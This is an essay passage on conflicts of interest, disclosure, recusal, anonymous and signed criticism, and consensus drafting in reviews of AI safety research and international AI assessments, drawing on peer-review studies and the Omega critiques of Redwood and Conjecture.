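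The 18 industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which make the models whose risks the report describes and know things about them that nobody else does. Bengio and colleagues state that the independent writing team had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' feedback where appropriate. That is a reasonable safeguard, but the list of reviewers doesn't show whether a company's feedback corrected an error or softened a sentence.

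Affiliations also disclose little. They don't cover grants, shares or consulting, and "Independent", which appears beside two of the writers, doesn't show who employed them last year. Affiliations can be wrong, too. The UK government's July 2025 list of countries' nominees to the report's advisory panel gives South Korea's nominee the same job as Nigeria's, technical adviser to a communications minister, which is presumably a copying mistake. The same list shows that Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony, so the panel of national representatives has industry ties too.

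### The rules for official panels

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the principles and procedures for the series, including the principle that reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". It contains no disclosure form or rule about when a contributor should step aside, and nobody has the job of examining interests. The chair chooses the writers and has the final say on wording, so managing conflicts probably falls to him in practice.

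The UK government meant to review these rules before further reports. However, the update log on its page for the rules runs to July 2025 and records only a change to the list of panel members. The organisers of the 2026 edition may have had an internal procedure, but it would not have helped readers, who couldn't know about it.

The United Nations adopted stricter written rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates for its scientific panel on AI to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts at nomination, and members to keep doing so after appointment. No more than two of the 40 members may share an affiliation or a nationality. An earlier UN draft (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts, although it explicitly covered potential and perceived conflicts as well as actual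 ones.

The final resolution doesn't settle who reads the disclosures, whether the public may see them, or what happens when a conflict is serious. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and adopted a vague text out of political expediency. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving a Russian nominee, according to the Digital Watch Observatory's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The resolution does not assign anyone to decide whether Ukraine was right.

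The panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out in July. It lists each member's country but not their employer. It names the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and notes that every member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. This promise addresses the risk of a ministry telling its expert what to write, but not the risk that owning shares in an AI company could influence a member's judgment.

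Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the report did not declare individual members' interests or give the amounts or conditions of the donations, though they said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They were also uneasy that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research of some of the panel's most prominent members, which is another tie of theory. The critics had ties too, since Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, had received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both ties at the end, so readers can quickly take them into account.

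The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report also share people. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the report and members of the panel. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the report's advisory panel in 2025, is also a member of the UN panel. If the two assessments agree about a risk, an official should count their agreement as somewhat less than two independent opinions.

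The IPCC has the procedure that both AI bodies lack. Before starting work, its authors fill in a form about their jobs, consulting, research funding, investments, patents and who pays for their travel, and they update it every year. An author can resolve a conflict by selling shares, for instance, or by staying out of the relevant discussions. The officials in charge of the relevant part of the assessment decide whether an author has a conflict that can't be resolved, and hard cases go to a standing committee that includes two legal experts from other UN bodies. The committee may let an author with an unresolved conflict stay if the person has something unique to contribute, but it must then publish the conflict and its reasons for making the exception.

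The forms are confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. Readers of an IPCC report therefore know less about an individual author than readers of the Shallow Review know about its funding, and they have to trust the people who checked. Those checks depend on the quality of the forms. In March 2013 the IPCC's committee examined all 45 forms from its senior elected officials and found no conflicts. Some committee members had earlier worried that the forms contained too little information, and the committee had agreed to ask 13 of the officials for more detail. The result may mean that there were no conflicts, or that the forms couldn't reveal them.

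Other bodies publish more. Tucker and colleagues point to the European Medicines Agency, which puts experts' individual declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization, which discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. They recommend itemised public declarations, a standing committee and rules for stepping aside for the UN panel.

### What expertise is worth

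Strict rules are harder to justify because excluding people with ties has a drawback. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) measured this drawback at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score applications for biomedical research grants.

The reasoning starts from a simple model, which appears with the detailed results in an earlier draft, Li (2013). A committee should fund an application if its expected quality is higher than U, the value of using the money elsewhere. A reviewer with no stake recommends funding when

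expected quality > U

A reviewer who works in the applicant's area can judge quality more precisely, but also gets a private benefit B from seeing the area funded, and so recommends funding when

expected quality > U − B

If U is 6 and B is 1, this reviewer will recommend anything that looks better than a 5. The committee should still follow the advice if B is small, but should ignore it once B is so large that the recommendation carries no useful information. Unlike Larks's readers, the committee in the model knows which applications the reviewer has a stake in.

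Li tested this with 93,558 applications. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH committees have temporary members and permanent ones, who serve for four years and have more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of members but by different numbers of permanent members. Simply comparing cited and uncited applicants would have confused favouritism with merit, because good scientists get cited more.

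She also needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications. Applicants for these grants have often nearly finished the research they propose. She therefore matched each application to papers the applicant published on the same topic around that time, and counted the citations to those papers.

One more permanent committee member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by about 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Bias accounted for about 0.5 of those points, the same advantage as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. But committees were also more than 50% better at distinguishing good applications from bad ones when a permanent member was close to the work. When Li simulated committees that treated these applicants as strangers, about 2,500 decisions changed, and the funded research produced 2–3% fewer publications and citations.

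The published paper cautiously concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. The NIH already barred applicants' co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on their applications, so Li measured the value of shared research interests among the reviewers who remained. Her result therefore does not support letting people grade their employer.

A loss of 2–3% is also fairly small, and an organisation that badly needs public trust could reasonably accept slightly worse judgements in return for fewer conflicts of interest. Another of Li's worries about insiders, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), was that a field that looks like a club may put off newcomers. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, because people in a popular area cite one another even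 if the whole area is on the wrong track. This would be a serious problem in AI safety, where a research agenda can be popular for years before anyone learns whether it works.

Friendship and other social ties seem to do more damage. In *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science*, Fisman, Shi and colleagues studied elections to China's national academies of science and engineering. Candidates from the same home town as a member of the selection committee were 39% more likely to be elected. Those who got in were half as likely to have a high-impact publication as elected candidates without the tie. A shared home town doesn't help a committee member judge a candidate's research, so these ties probably added bias with little expertise to make up for it.

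Reviewers who work in the same area as an applicant don't always favour the applicant. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose own work was closer to a proposal judged it more harshly. Specialists may see more flaws, or dislike rivals. So a reader who learns that a reviewer works in the same area can't safely assume that the grade is too high.

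Most of the evidence on financial conflicts of interest comes from medicine. Medical systematic reviews are a fair comparison for field reviews because both summarise other people's research. *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* classified 59 conclusions by whether they favoured screening, and compared them with the reviewers' declared interests.

| Review authors | Favourable conclusions |
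|---|---|
| Declared a financial interest | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Made no statement | 9 of 19 (47%) |
| Declared no financial interest | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| Corresponding author a clinician | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Corresponding author not a clinician | 13 of 40 (32%) |

The differences are large, but only eight conclusions came with a declared interest. If two of those verdicts had been different, the 75% would have fallen to 50%. Profession made about as much difference as money. Clinicians may favour screening because they have seen it help patients, because it is part of their work, or because they understand something that epidemiologists miss. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

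Original medical studies show a similar pattern. *Differences in the reporting of conflicts of interest and sponsorships* cites an analysis of treatment studies in two leading medical journals, in which studies with financial conflicts had 2.35 times the odds of reporting positive results. If half of the studies without conflicts were positive, about 70% of those with conflicts would be. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 5.09). The money may not have caused the difference, since companies can choose to fund researchers and treatments that already look promising.

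### Choosing a remedy

Disclosure takes little effort and is much more useful beside the verdict it affects than in a general statement at the front of a review. When Mowshowitz mentions his ties to Lightcone Infrastructure, his top recommendation to donors, readers know which recommendation to discount. Readers should also be careful not to penalise reviewers for disclosing conflicts. *Conflicts of interest and industry funding declared in systematic reviews of interventions* found that, in 2019, 50% of reviews from Cochrane, a network known for its strict methods, declared that an author had a financial conflict, compared with 16% in other journals. Cochrane's authors may have had more conflicts, but they may also have filled in the forms more thoroughly.

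Someone other than the reviewer can check the declarations. For *Conflict of interest and risk of bias in systematic reviews on methylphenidate*, two researchers independently searched public websites and the review authors' other papers for financial ties. Declarations in the other papers mostly confirmed what the researchers already knew, but were critical in a few cases. An organisation that commissions a field review could do the same in a few days. The search would miss friendships, and it wouldn't work for a pseudonymous reviewer unless the organisation knew the reviewer's identity.

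How well recusal works, with reviewers staying out of decisions about work they have ties to, depends on how common those ties are. Suppose six people grade a set of organisations, and each grader has an independent 30% chance of a tie to any given organisation. After recusals, each organisation has about four graders left on average, and only about 1% of organisations have fewer than two. If the chance is 70%, the average falls below two, and 42% of organisations have one grader or none. Real ties also cluster around the largest and best-known groups, so those groups would lose the most graders. Someone who works alone and may have ties to everybody, as was the case for Larks in 2021, could not review anything under full recusal.

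Partial recusal would keep more of the expertise. The reviewer with the tie answers factual questions in writing, such as how many attempts a result took, and leaves the grade to others. Fisman and colleagues found that the whole home-town advantage arose at the stage with an in-person meeting, which offers some support for keeping such reviewers out of the room. Their written answers can still be slanted, so the graders need to know who wrote them.

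Outside reviewers have fewer ties to the field but also know less about it. The outsiders in Li's simulation were still biomedical scientists judging biomedical research. A commissioner who excluded everyone with ties to AI safety might have to hire people much further from the subject, and would probably lose more than the 2–3% in Li's simulation. Outsiders seem better suited to jobs that need less specialist knowledge, such as choosing the graders, examining their declarations of interest and checking that the written reasons support the grades.

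A mixed panel allows members to have ties but selects them so that their ties differ. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have allowed each working group to include up to three experts with ties to industry, which limits their influence while keeping their knowledge. Mixing works well when the conflict is a commitment to a theory. A panel on echo auditing should include someone who thinks behavioural tests are promising and someone who thinks they are hopeless, and it should publish their disagreement if they can't resolve it.

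For a graded review of AI safety organisations, the best arrangement is probably a small mixed panel with partial recusal and a disclosure beside each grade. It would not balance out a shared funder, though, if reviewers with different theories all depend on the same foundation. The commissioner could look for at least one grader whose income comes from elsewhere, perhaps a university researcher in computer security or statistics. Ideally, several donors would also fund the review itself. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooled contributions for the UN panel, so that no single government's support is linked to particular findings. Pooling could also help a private review whose main funder pays for much of the research under review.

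## Publishing negative judgments about colleagues' work

A reviewer with no ties to anyone may still keep quiet about bad work. Larks explained why in the section on poor-quality research in his 2018 review. AI safety had attracted many new researchers as it became more respectable and better funded, and he thought a considerable amount of their work was weak. Many papers amounted to "just use ML [machine learning] to learn ethics", and he thought ordinary peer review was extremely bad at dealing with them.

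Larks wrote that most scientists simply ignore weak work, except in extreme cases such as anti-vaccine claims. He called this a "conspiracy of silence". Staying silent takes little effort and annoys nobody, but enough weak papers can damage a field's reputation, put off good researchers and use up scarce funding. Each reader also has to discover the same faults alone. Bad papers are less obvious than insiders may assume. Larks had several times met people he respected who took seriously work he considered rubbish. Several times, too, someone he respected had argued persuasively that work he admired was very bad, and he had learned of that opinion only by chance.

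The point about chance is the best part of the argument, because it doesn't depend on Larks being right about any particular paper. If competent readers disagree this often, they would all gain from hearing one another's reasons.

Larks made the case for speaking up but said he would mostly stay silent. He disliked acting unilaterally, and he departed from the convention only by admitting that he was following it. He repeated the section in 2021 with two notable changes. He dropped a paragraph about two occasions when effective altruists had publicly criticised organisations for poor work and, he thought, had turned out to be right to do so. He added that he was "somewhat selfishly conflict-averse".

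He still criticised papers he discussed. In 2021 he doubted that one proposal for making AI systems truthful would differ much from a dominant ideology censoring its rivals. The convention mattered more for papers he left out, since readers couldn't tell whether he had missed a paper, run out of time or thought it was bad. The missing infra-Bayesianism entry was probably an oversight, but some readers could have taken it for a judgment.

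### The case for silence

Suppose 200 readers each lose three hours to a flawed paper on echo auditing, the invented agenda, before they notice the flaw, for a total of 600 hours. A reviewer who has already found the flaw could explain it in ten hours and might spend another twenty answering objections. If a quarter of the readers saw her critique first, they would save 150 hours, five times what she spent. But she would do all the work herself, and the people whose paper she criticized might later review her grant application. Writing the critique could therefore leave her worse off even when it is well worth it for the field.

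Readers also benefit when a reviewer stays on good terms with the organisations he reviews. Larks depended on organisations to answer his questions about budgets and hiring, and a group that expects public criticism may stop replying. His next review would then contain less information about the groups that most needed scrutiny.

Newcomers have the most to lose from a harsh public review. A student's first paper may be all most people know about her, and a harsh verdict from a widely read reviewer could hurt her reputation for years. She would probably learn as much from a private email. The email wouldn't help other readers, but few of them may have planned to rely on the paper.

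Early ideas also need some protection, because promising and hopeless projects can look alike for a long time. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, made this argument when anonymous critics called the failure of one of its projects predictable. He said people had advised him against many of his own most successful projects because they expected them to fail. If those projects had failed, these people could have called that predictable too. A commenter on *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, the critics' series, worried that judging ambitious groups on early output would push researchers towards small, safe steps.

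The critics replied that patience should have a limit. They calculated that $10 million would pay for about 33 years of one person's work at a generous $300,000 a year, which is enough to try several approaches. They also expected good researchers' failures to teach other people something. This limit seems sensible, because silence is fairly easy to defend for a student's paper but much harder for an organisation that has spent $10 million and is asking for more.

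### Do researchers hold back?

Surveys give some idea of what researchers privately think of their field. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) covers about 125 researchers in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. The researchers said how far they agreed with various statements, then predicted how their community would answer. If researchers were hiding low opinions of whole lines of work, their colleagues should have predicted those opinions badly.

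Respondents were good at guessing their colleagues' views on the main research directions. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what models can do, and interpretability, which examines their inner workings. They were least enthusiastic about theory, and they knew that their colleagues felt the same way. They also generally thought that the field was not on track to solve alignment.

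Respondents also misjudged one another on other subjects. They generally did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but predicted that the community did. In a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists, respondents predicted that the community would give work on AI and other existential risks an average score of 4.43 for how promising it was, but the real average was 3.84. AE Studio noted that funding was closer to the predictions than to the real opinions, and suggested that people had mistaken the priorities of large funders for the community's view. People could make a similar mistake about research groups. For example, if nobody publishes a judgment of Second Telling, a newcomer may treat its latest grant as a judgment of its work.

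The alignment survey has clear limits. AE Studio recruited almost everyone through posts on two forums, and it interpreted the results as support for the neglected approaches it wanted to pursue itself. Respondents also rated broad directions, and it is harder to write that Tarn Lab's last paper was a waste of money than to call theory unpromising, which needn't upset any particular theorist.

*Expert Survey* (2025), a newer survey, has the same limit. In it, 53 specialists rated the importance and tractability of 105 research areas out of 5, and the organisers multiplied the two averages. Overseeing and monitoring AI agents scored 4.67 × 4.22, or about 19.7 out of 25. The top-ranked areas again leaned towards practical evaluation and monitoring rather than theory. Because the organisers published the full results, the areas at the bottom received a public negative judgment that no individual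 expert had to sign. This is a clever way around the convention, but the numbers of raters look small. Nine people appear to have rated oversight of agents and only four tests of hacking ability. With four raters, one person changing a mark from 5 to 1 lowers the average by a whole point.

People in AI safety can be blunt about unnamed colleagues. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), common complaints about the movement included insularity and too little independent thought. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, many researchers were doing theory with little connection to real models, and most of the rest were doing work only vaguely related to the problem. One respondent to the 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* said that most of the field's fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs". A student choosing between two fellowships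 gets little help from that remark, because she doesn't know which ones the respondent meant.

These results suggest that researchers mostly withhold names. They don't show how often researchers decide not to publish a low opinion of a particular group. A survey could measure this directly by having researchers grade named organisations in confidence and say which grades they would be willing to publish under their own names.

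*The incidence and role of negative citations in science* (Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl, 2015) measured criticism of specific papers in another field, immunology. The study used software to find citations that pointed out a flaw or disagreed with a finding, among about 760,000 citations in nearly 16,000 articles from the *Journal of Immunology*. Only 2.4% of the citations were negative, and about 7% of the cited papers received at least one.

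A low rate doesn't prove that immunologists were holding back, since scientists cite most papers for background and have no reason to criticise them. Negative citations tended to concern higher-quality papers and to dispute their findings rather than their theories or methods. Scientists apparently criticised work that mattered and ignored the rest, much as Larks described. The critics tended to be close to the authors in discipline and professional network, but not geographically. Specialists are best able to find flaws, and criticism may be easier when the critic and the author don't work in the same place. Criticism could therefore be harder in AI safety, because so many of its researchers work in or around Berkeley, San Francisco and London.

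### Showing the draft to the people criticised

The mildest way to publish a negative judgment is to send it first to the people it concerns. In 2021, Larks shared his draft sections with at least 22 organisations. This is good practice even for praise, because the people described can correct factual errors, such as where their office is or who left last year. Anthropic was not among the 22 he named, and after publication a reader had to tell him that the company was in San Francisco, not Berkeley. Sharing drafts doesn't catch every error, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which received one, still had to correct its name after publication.

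The Shallow Review used a broader version of this in 2025. The team asked ten friends in AI safety to read the whole draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best.

A reviewer who shares a draft may end up negotiating her verdict along with the facts. Suppose she sends Second Telling a paragraph that says its method has stalled. Second Telling replies that she has the wrong detection rate for one experiment, that a new paper is coming in March, and that "stalled" will hurt its fundraising. She should correct the rate. She might mention the new paper, but it gives her no reason to change her opinion until she can read it. The fundraising is irrelevant to whether the method works, but she is most likely to remember that part of the email. If she changes "stalled" to "progressed more slowly than hoped", readers won't know about the change.

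A reviewer can reduce this danger by telling the organisation in advance that she will correct errors but keep control of her judgments, by offering to print its reply, and by publishing a log of later changes. The anonymous critics of Redwood did much of this. They sent drafts to both organisations they criticised, dated their substantive edits, and added one organisation's full response to their post. Even so, a reader found a mistake that no one had caught in the drafts. The critics had written that no other non-profit lab had received as much money from Redwood's main funder, but OpenAI had received a $30 million grant from it in 2017, while still a non-profit.

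### Anonymous criticism: the Omega critiques

The critics called themselves Omega. Their two main authors were a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical person from the effective altruism community. In 2023 they published critiques of Redwood and of Conjecture, a London start-up, and then an introduction to the series. They wanted to evaluate organisations with more than $10 million in funding that had received little outside scrutiny. They wrote that most criticism of such organisations took place in private conversations that junior people couldn't hear, so newcomers tended to apply to the most prominent groups.

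Redwood had received about $21 million, of which about $14 million was for its own work and the rest for running Constellation, a shared office. Omega mainly criticised Redwood for producing too little for the money. They estimated that Redwood had 3.5 times the annual funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI without producing 3.5 times as much. They thought Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers and that this had led to avoidable failures, such as an attempt to train a language model so thoroughly that it would never write about someone being injured. Omega pointed out that hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade failing at similar problems. They also criticised Redwood for publishing little, for its close ties to its main funder, and for a harsh working culture in which people lost their jobs with little warning after personal setbacks.

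Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, thanked Omega and wrote that he shared many of its concerns but had important disagreements. He agreed that the rate of research output was too low and blamed much of this on weak management. Steinhardt disputed the assessment of one of Redwood's leaders, and some of Omega's contributors changed their minds. A former employee wrote that they had had an awful experience for the reasons Omega gave and hadn't known that others had too. They could not have learned this from someone else's private complaint.

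Omega reported that about ten people felt social pressure at Constellation to defer or to act in a certain way. In one of the most useful replies, Larks objected that this was too broad to mean anything, since every organisation expects its members to behave in certain ways, such as wiping down the exercise machines. Omega accepted that the claim was hard to judge and rewrote the passage to describe people who felt they had to agree with funders and senior staff over lunch. The new version was still second-hand, but readers could tell what the complaint was.

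The second critique, of Conjecture, was harsher. The company had raised about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors. Omega judged that its research, taken together, fell below the standard of a workshop paper, a lower bar than a conference paper. They thought Conjecture had hired too fast, growing from 4 people to at least 22, and had no clear plan for balancing profit with safety. They also accused the company and its chief executive of misrepresenting themselves to funders and government officials. They generally advised people to work elsewhere and funders to wait until Conjecture had dealt with Omega's concerns.

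Conjecture called Omega's draft a "hit piece" in a reply that Omega published in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. It complained that Omega had hidden the details of private conversations, so it couldn't answer the charges properly, and had written nothing positive about its chief executive. It also accused Omega of drawing on confidential discussions with a group of grantmakers. Omega answered that more than 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions. They removed two details related to those discussions and made the tone more neutral, but refused to rewrite the post as a set of questions.

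Although the two organisations reacted very differently, both conceded much of the charge about research output. Conjecture wrote that it had already publicly admitted its output was weak. Anyone could test that charge by reading the papers, so it hardly mattered who had made it. Readers couldn't test the accusation of misrepresentation, because Omega's sources had asked for confidentiality and Omega gave no details. They had to trust unnamed sources quoted by unnamed authors. As a reader told Omega, because the authors were anonymous, any trust they had earned through their own work couldn't support the claims with ambiguous evidence. Readers should give very little weight to an accusation like this unless someone they trust can confirm it, particularly when it concerns a person's character.

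Omega stayed anonymous because they thought signing would be professionally unwise. They also warned readers not to assume that Omega was unbiased or had nothing to gain. Like Larks's blanket warning, this didn't help readers decide which judgments to discount, since a competitor for the same grants could have written the same sentence.

*Against anonymous hit pieces* proposed that a small panel of trusted people from different organisations learn who the critics are and check their credentials, funding and biases, without revealing their names. This is a good idea, and one experienced editor could probably do the job. The proposal itself came from a throwaway account. A commenter observed that if people needed anonymity even to criticise an anonymous critic, they must fear the consequences more than the commenter had expected. This is only one case, but it supports Omega's decision.

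The forum's moderators left the Redwood critique up but attached a general notice. In it, they reminded readers that anyone can create an anonymous account and advised them to wait for corroboration before relying heavily on such posts.

Another complaint was that advising people not to join Conjecture required extremely strong evidence, particularly from someone without inside knowledge. Another commenter replied that nobody objects when a person publicly recommends an organisation as a great place doing great work and gives no evidence. The person who made the complaint later agreed that positive and negative recommendations should meet the same standard, and decided that his real objection was to the wording. The reply is persuasive. If only criticism needs evidence, readers will see plenty of unsupported praise and very little criticism, and will think too well of everybody. Accusations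 of dishonesty should still require stronger evidence, since they can do far more damage than a low opinion of someone's research.

Omega published anonymously, but the non-technical author still found the reaction to the Conjecture post hard to take. The author wrote in *Omega's shortform* that the post had taken many weekends and that commenters sometimes seemed to forget that Omega were people too. One reader replied that he had been considering a critique of Conjecture himself. He disagreed strongly with both of Omega's critiques but still wanted more people to examine organisations in the field.

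Omega had also planned to cover Constellation and Anthropic, but by May 2024 the account still listed only the two critiques and the introduction. Someone from the funding platform Manifund asked Omega for an opinion on Apollo Research, which had applied for money, and another reader was sorry that the series had stopped. Criticism of a whole field can easily stop when it depends on two volunteers who can't take public credit for their work.

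### Signing the criticism

A signature lets readers judge the critic's expertise and motives, but it may also make the critic gentler. Medical journals have tested this in randomised trials where some reviewers signed their reports and others stayed anonymous.

Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, ran a trial at the *BMJ*. They sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers, one of whom would be named to the authors. Walsh, Rooney and colleagues (2000), in *Open peer review*, asked reviewers for the *British Journal of Psychiatry* whether they would sign their reviews. They then randomly assigned 408 manuscripts to signed or unsigned review by those who had agreed.

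| | van Rooyen and colleagues | Walsh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | 35% declined to review if named, 23% if anonymous | 76% agreed to sign |
| Quality of signed reviews | No significant difference | Higher |
| Recommendations | No significant difference | Signers more likely to favour publication |
| Time taken | No significant difference | Longer |

Walsh and colleagues also found that signed reviews were more courteous. The trials' results therefore conflict on whether signing changes what reviewers write, including whether it makes them more lenient, which matters most here. The difference in design may explain some of this. Everyone in the psychiatry trial had already agreed to sign, so that trial can't show how the quarter who were unwilling to sign would have behaved. The *BMJ* trial was also smaller and could have missed a modest effect.

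Both trials suggest that a minority of reviewers would rather not sign. In the *BMJ* trial, about 77 of every 100 people invited would review anonymously and about 65 would review under their own names, so requiring signatures lost roughly one in six willing reviewers. The loss is worse if those reviewers tend to be junior or to have the harshest opinions.

The pressure to soften criticism is probably greater in a field review. In these trials, only an editor and the paper's few authors would see a signed report. Someone who grades AI safety organisations publishes the grades to the whole field, including possible future employers. The trials may therefore understate how much signing would soften a graded review.

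People still sign harsh opinions. For *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland spent about 75 hours describing some two dozen groups and approaches, and added at least one opinion on each. Larsen wrote that Anthropic's work on making a language model helpful, honest and harmless didn't seem to tackle the core problems. He also thought the Center on Long-Term Risk's theoretical research on preventing futures with vast amounts of suffering was not very tractable. After someone from the centre commented, Larsen and Lifland rightly added work they had missed and kept the negative opinion. They had also marked their opinions as tentative and often gave probabilities, so readers could see exactly where they disagreed with them.

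More recent signed criticism has often addressed whole research programmes. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers had relied too much on anecdotes, credited the animals with human traits too readily and lacked a strong theory. They urged researchers who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes. Several of these critics worked inside the field, at the UK's AI Security Institute. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that years of effort to explain neural networks piece by piece had produced little of practical use. Because they signed it, readers could find out that Hendrycks had helped to develop a rival approach. Tucker and colleagues also signed their 2026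 critique of the UN panel.

Writing such a critique is less personally risky than writing that a particular six-person group should lose its funding. Critics can also start with their own work, as Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers did when they published disappointing results.

A catalogue review can report signed criticism without adding its own. Arb Research lists "standing critiques" so that newcomers can find them, and also tracks work that didn't pan out. Its entry for OpenAI links to several critics by name. This is helpful and requires little courage from the compilers, but readers can't tell from a bare link whether a critique is any good or whether the researchers have answered it. A short note saying whether they have replied, with a link to any reply, would solve the second problem.

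Reviewers who would still rather say nothing about weak papers can also publish a list of everything they read. Readers could then tell which papers a reviewer had missed and which she had read but chosen not to discuss. Authors might be insulted to see their papers listed without comment, so she would need to leave some good papers without comment too, and tell readers that she had. A single reviewer covering a few hundred papers would have to do this anyway.

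## Writing a consensus assessment

A researcher who won't publish a harsh verdict under her own name might do so alongside a hundred colleagues, because nobody could hold it against her in particular. This could make a consensus assessment franker than a review by one person, but the group has to share one text, and some members will think the verdict is wrong. How frank the assessment is depends a lot on who controls the wording.

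### How the 2026 report came together

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report took about a year to produce. Planning ran from February to July 2025, the writers used evidence published before December, and the report came out in February 2026.

Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers under the Chair: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. The team sent early drafts to outside specialists. It then combined the drafts and sent the whole text to 24 senior advisers, mostly prominent academics, and to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Companies and civil society groups also reviewed this version.

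These people disagree about a lot, and some of them would probably not agree on any forecast for the next ten years. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, have argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. Geoffrey Hinton, another senior adviser, has warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

The International AI Safety Report's advisers and writers don't have to agree, because none of them has a veto. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion, but under the UK government's 2024 rules Bengio, as Chair, could overrule them. Those rules formally covered only the interim version and the first full report, but the UK government was still directing readers to them in July 2025, when work on the second report was under way.

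The published procedure doesn't include a vote on the text, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair or any other contributor. "Consensus" is therefore a slightly stronger word than the process justifies. Readers can't find out how many of the 33 writers believe a given sentence.

### Where the objections go

Under the 2024 rules, the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring the advisory panel to agreement. If the panel can't agree, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version and can have any remaining disagreement printed in a footnote or an appendix. This option is open only to the panel, whose members are chosen by governments and international organisations, and not to the writers and senior advisers, who include many of the leading specialists.

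The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) follows this rule on a page headed "Differing views", which has two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. Seoighe found the report's general tone excessively negative. He worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that the report would then have less influence on policymakers. He also asked for more on how AI affects education and democracy, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

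The only printed complaint about tone is that the text was too alarming. This is weak evidence for or against blunting, because a writer who found the interim report too mild had no right to a note on that page.

Objections can still change later drafts. In Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), Seoighe said that Ireland had objected to the treatment of human rights in earlier drafts and that the team had dealt with the problem in later ones. He also described himself as a conduit for Irish AI experts, so he may represent several people's opinions. The narrower scope of the 2026 edition left human rights mainly to other assessments.

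The 2026 edition's table of contents lists no page of differing views. Perhaps no panel member still had an objection, none wanted to print one, or the practice has lapsed. The only visible sign of the most prominent disagreement over that edition is an absence from a list of countries.

### The United States withholds its support

In 2024, the advisory panel included Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 list of countries and organisations that nominated panel members includes China but not the United States. When the report came out, Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment.

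The public therefore doesn't know whether American officials objected to something in the text or were simply withdrawing from international agreements. The US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. Axios (2025) reported that no US officials spoke at a September 2025 AI safety event held alongside the UN General Assembly, though policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India did. This is weak evidence of a general withdrawal.

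The refusal could not block the report, because no country has to approve it. Governments could still influence the wording earlier. Writers who hope to keep a government's support may soften a paragraph before anybody asks them to. Panel members also have a reason to want text they can defend in their own capitals, since the UK government expects them to promote the findings there. An outsider would need the drafts and the reviewers' comments to check whether either of these happened, and the team does not appear to have published them.

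### How a joint text can lose strength

Suppose a committee is writing a paragraph on echo auditing, the invented research agenda. One member drafts "the method has stalled". Another objects, and the committee settles on "progress has been uneven", which everyone can accept because it could describe almost any agenda.

The committee also has to decide how to handle the fall in the detection rate from 70% to 30%. Two members think the experiments were too different to compare, so the committee leaves both figures out. Readers are even less likely to notice this omission than a vague phrase, because nothing in the finished text shows that the figures were left out.

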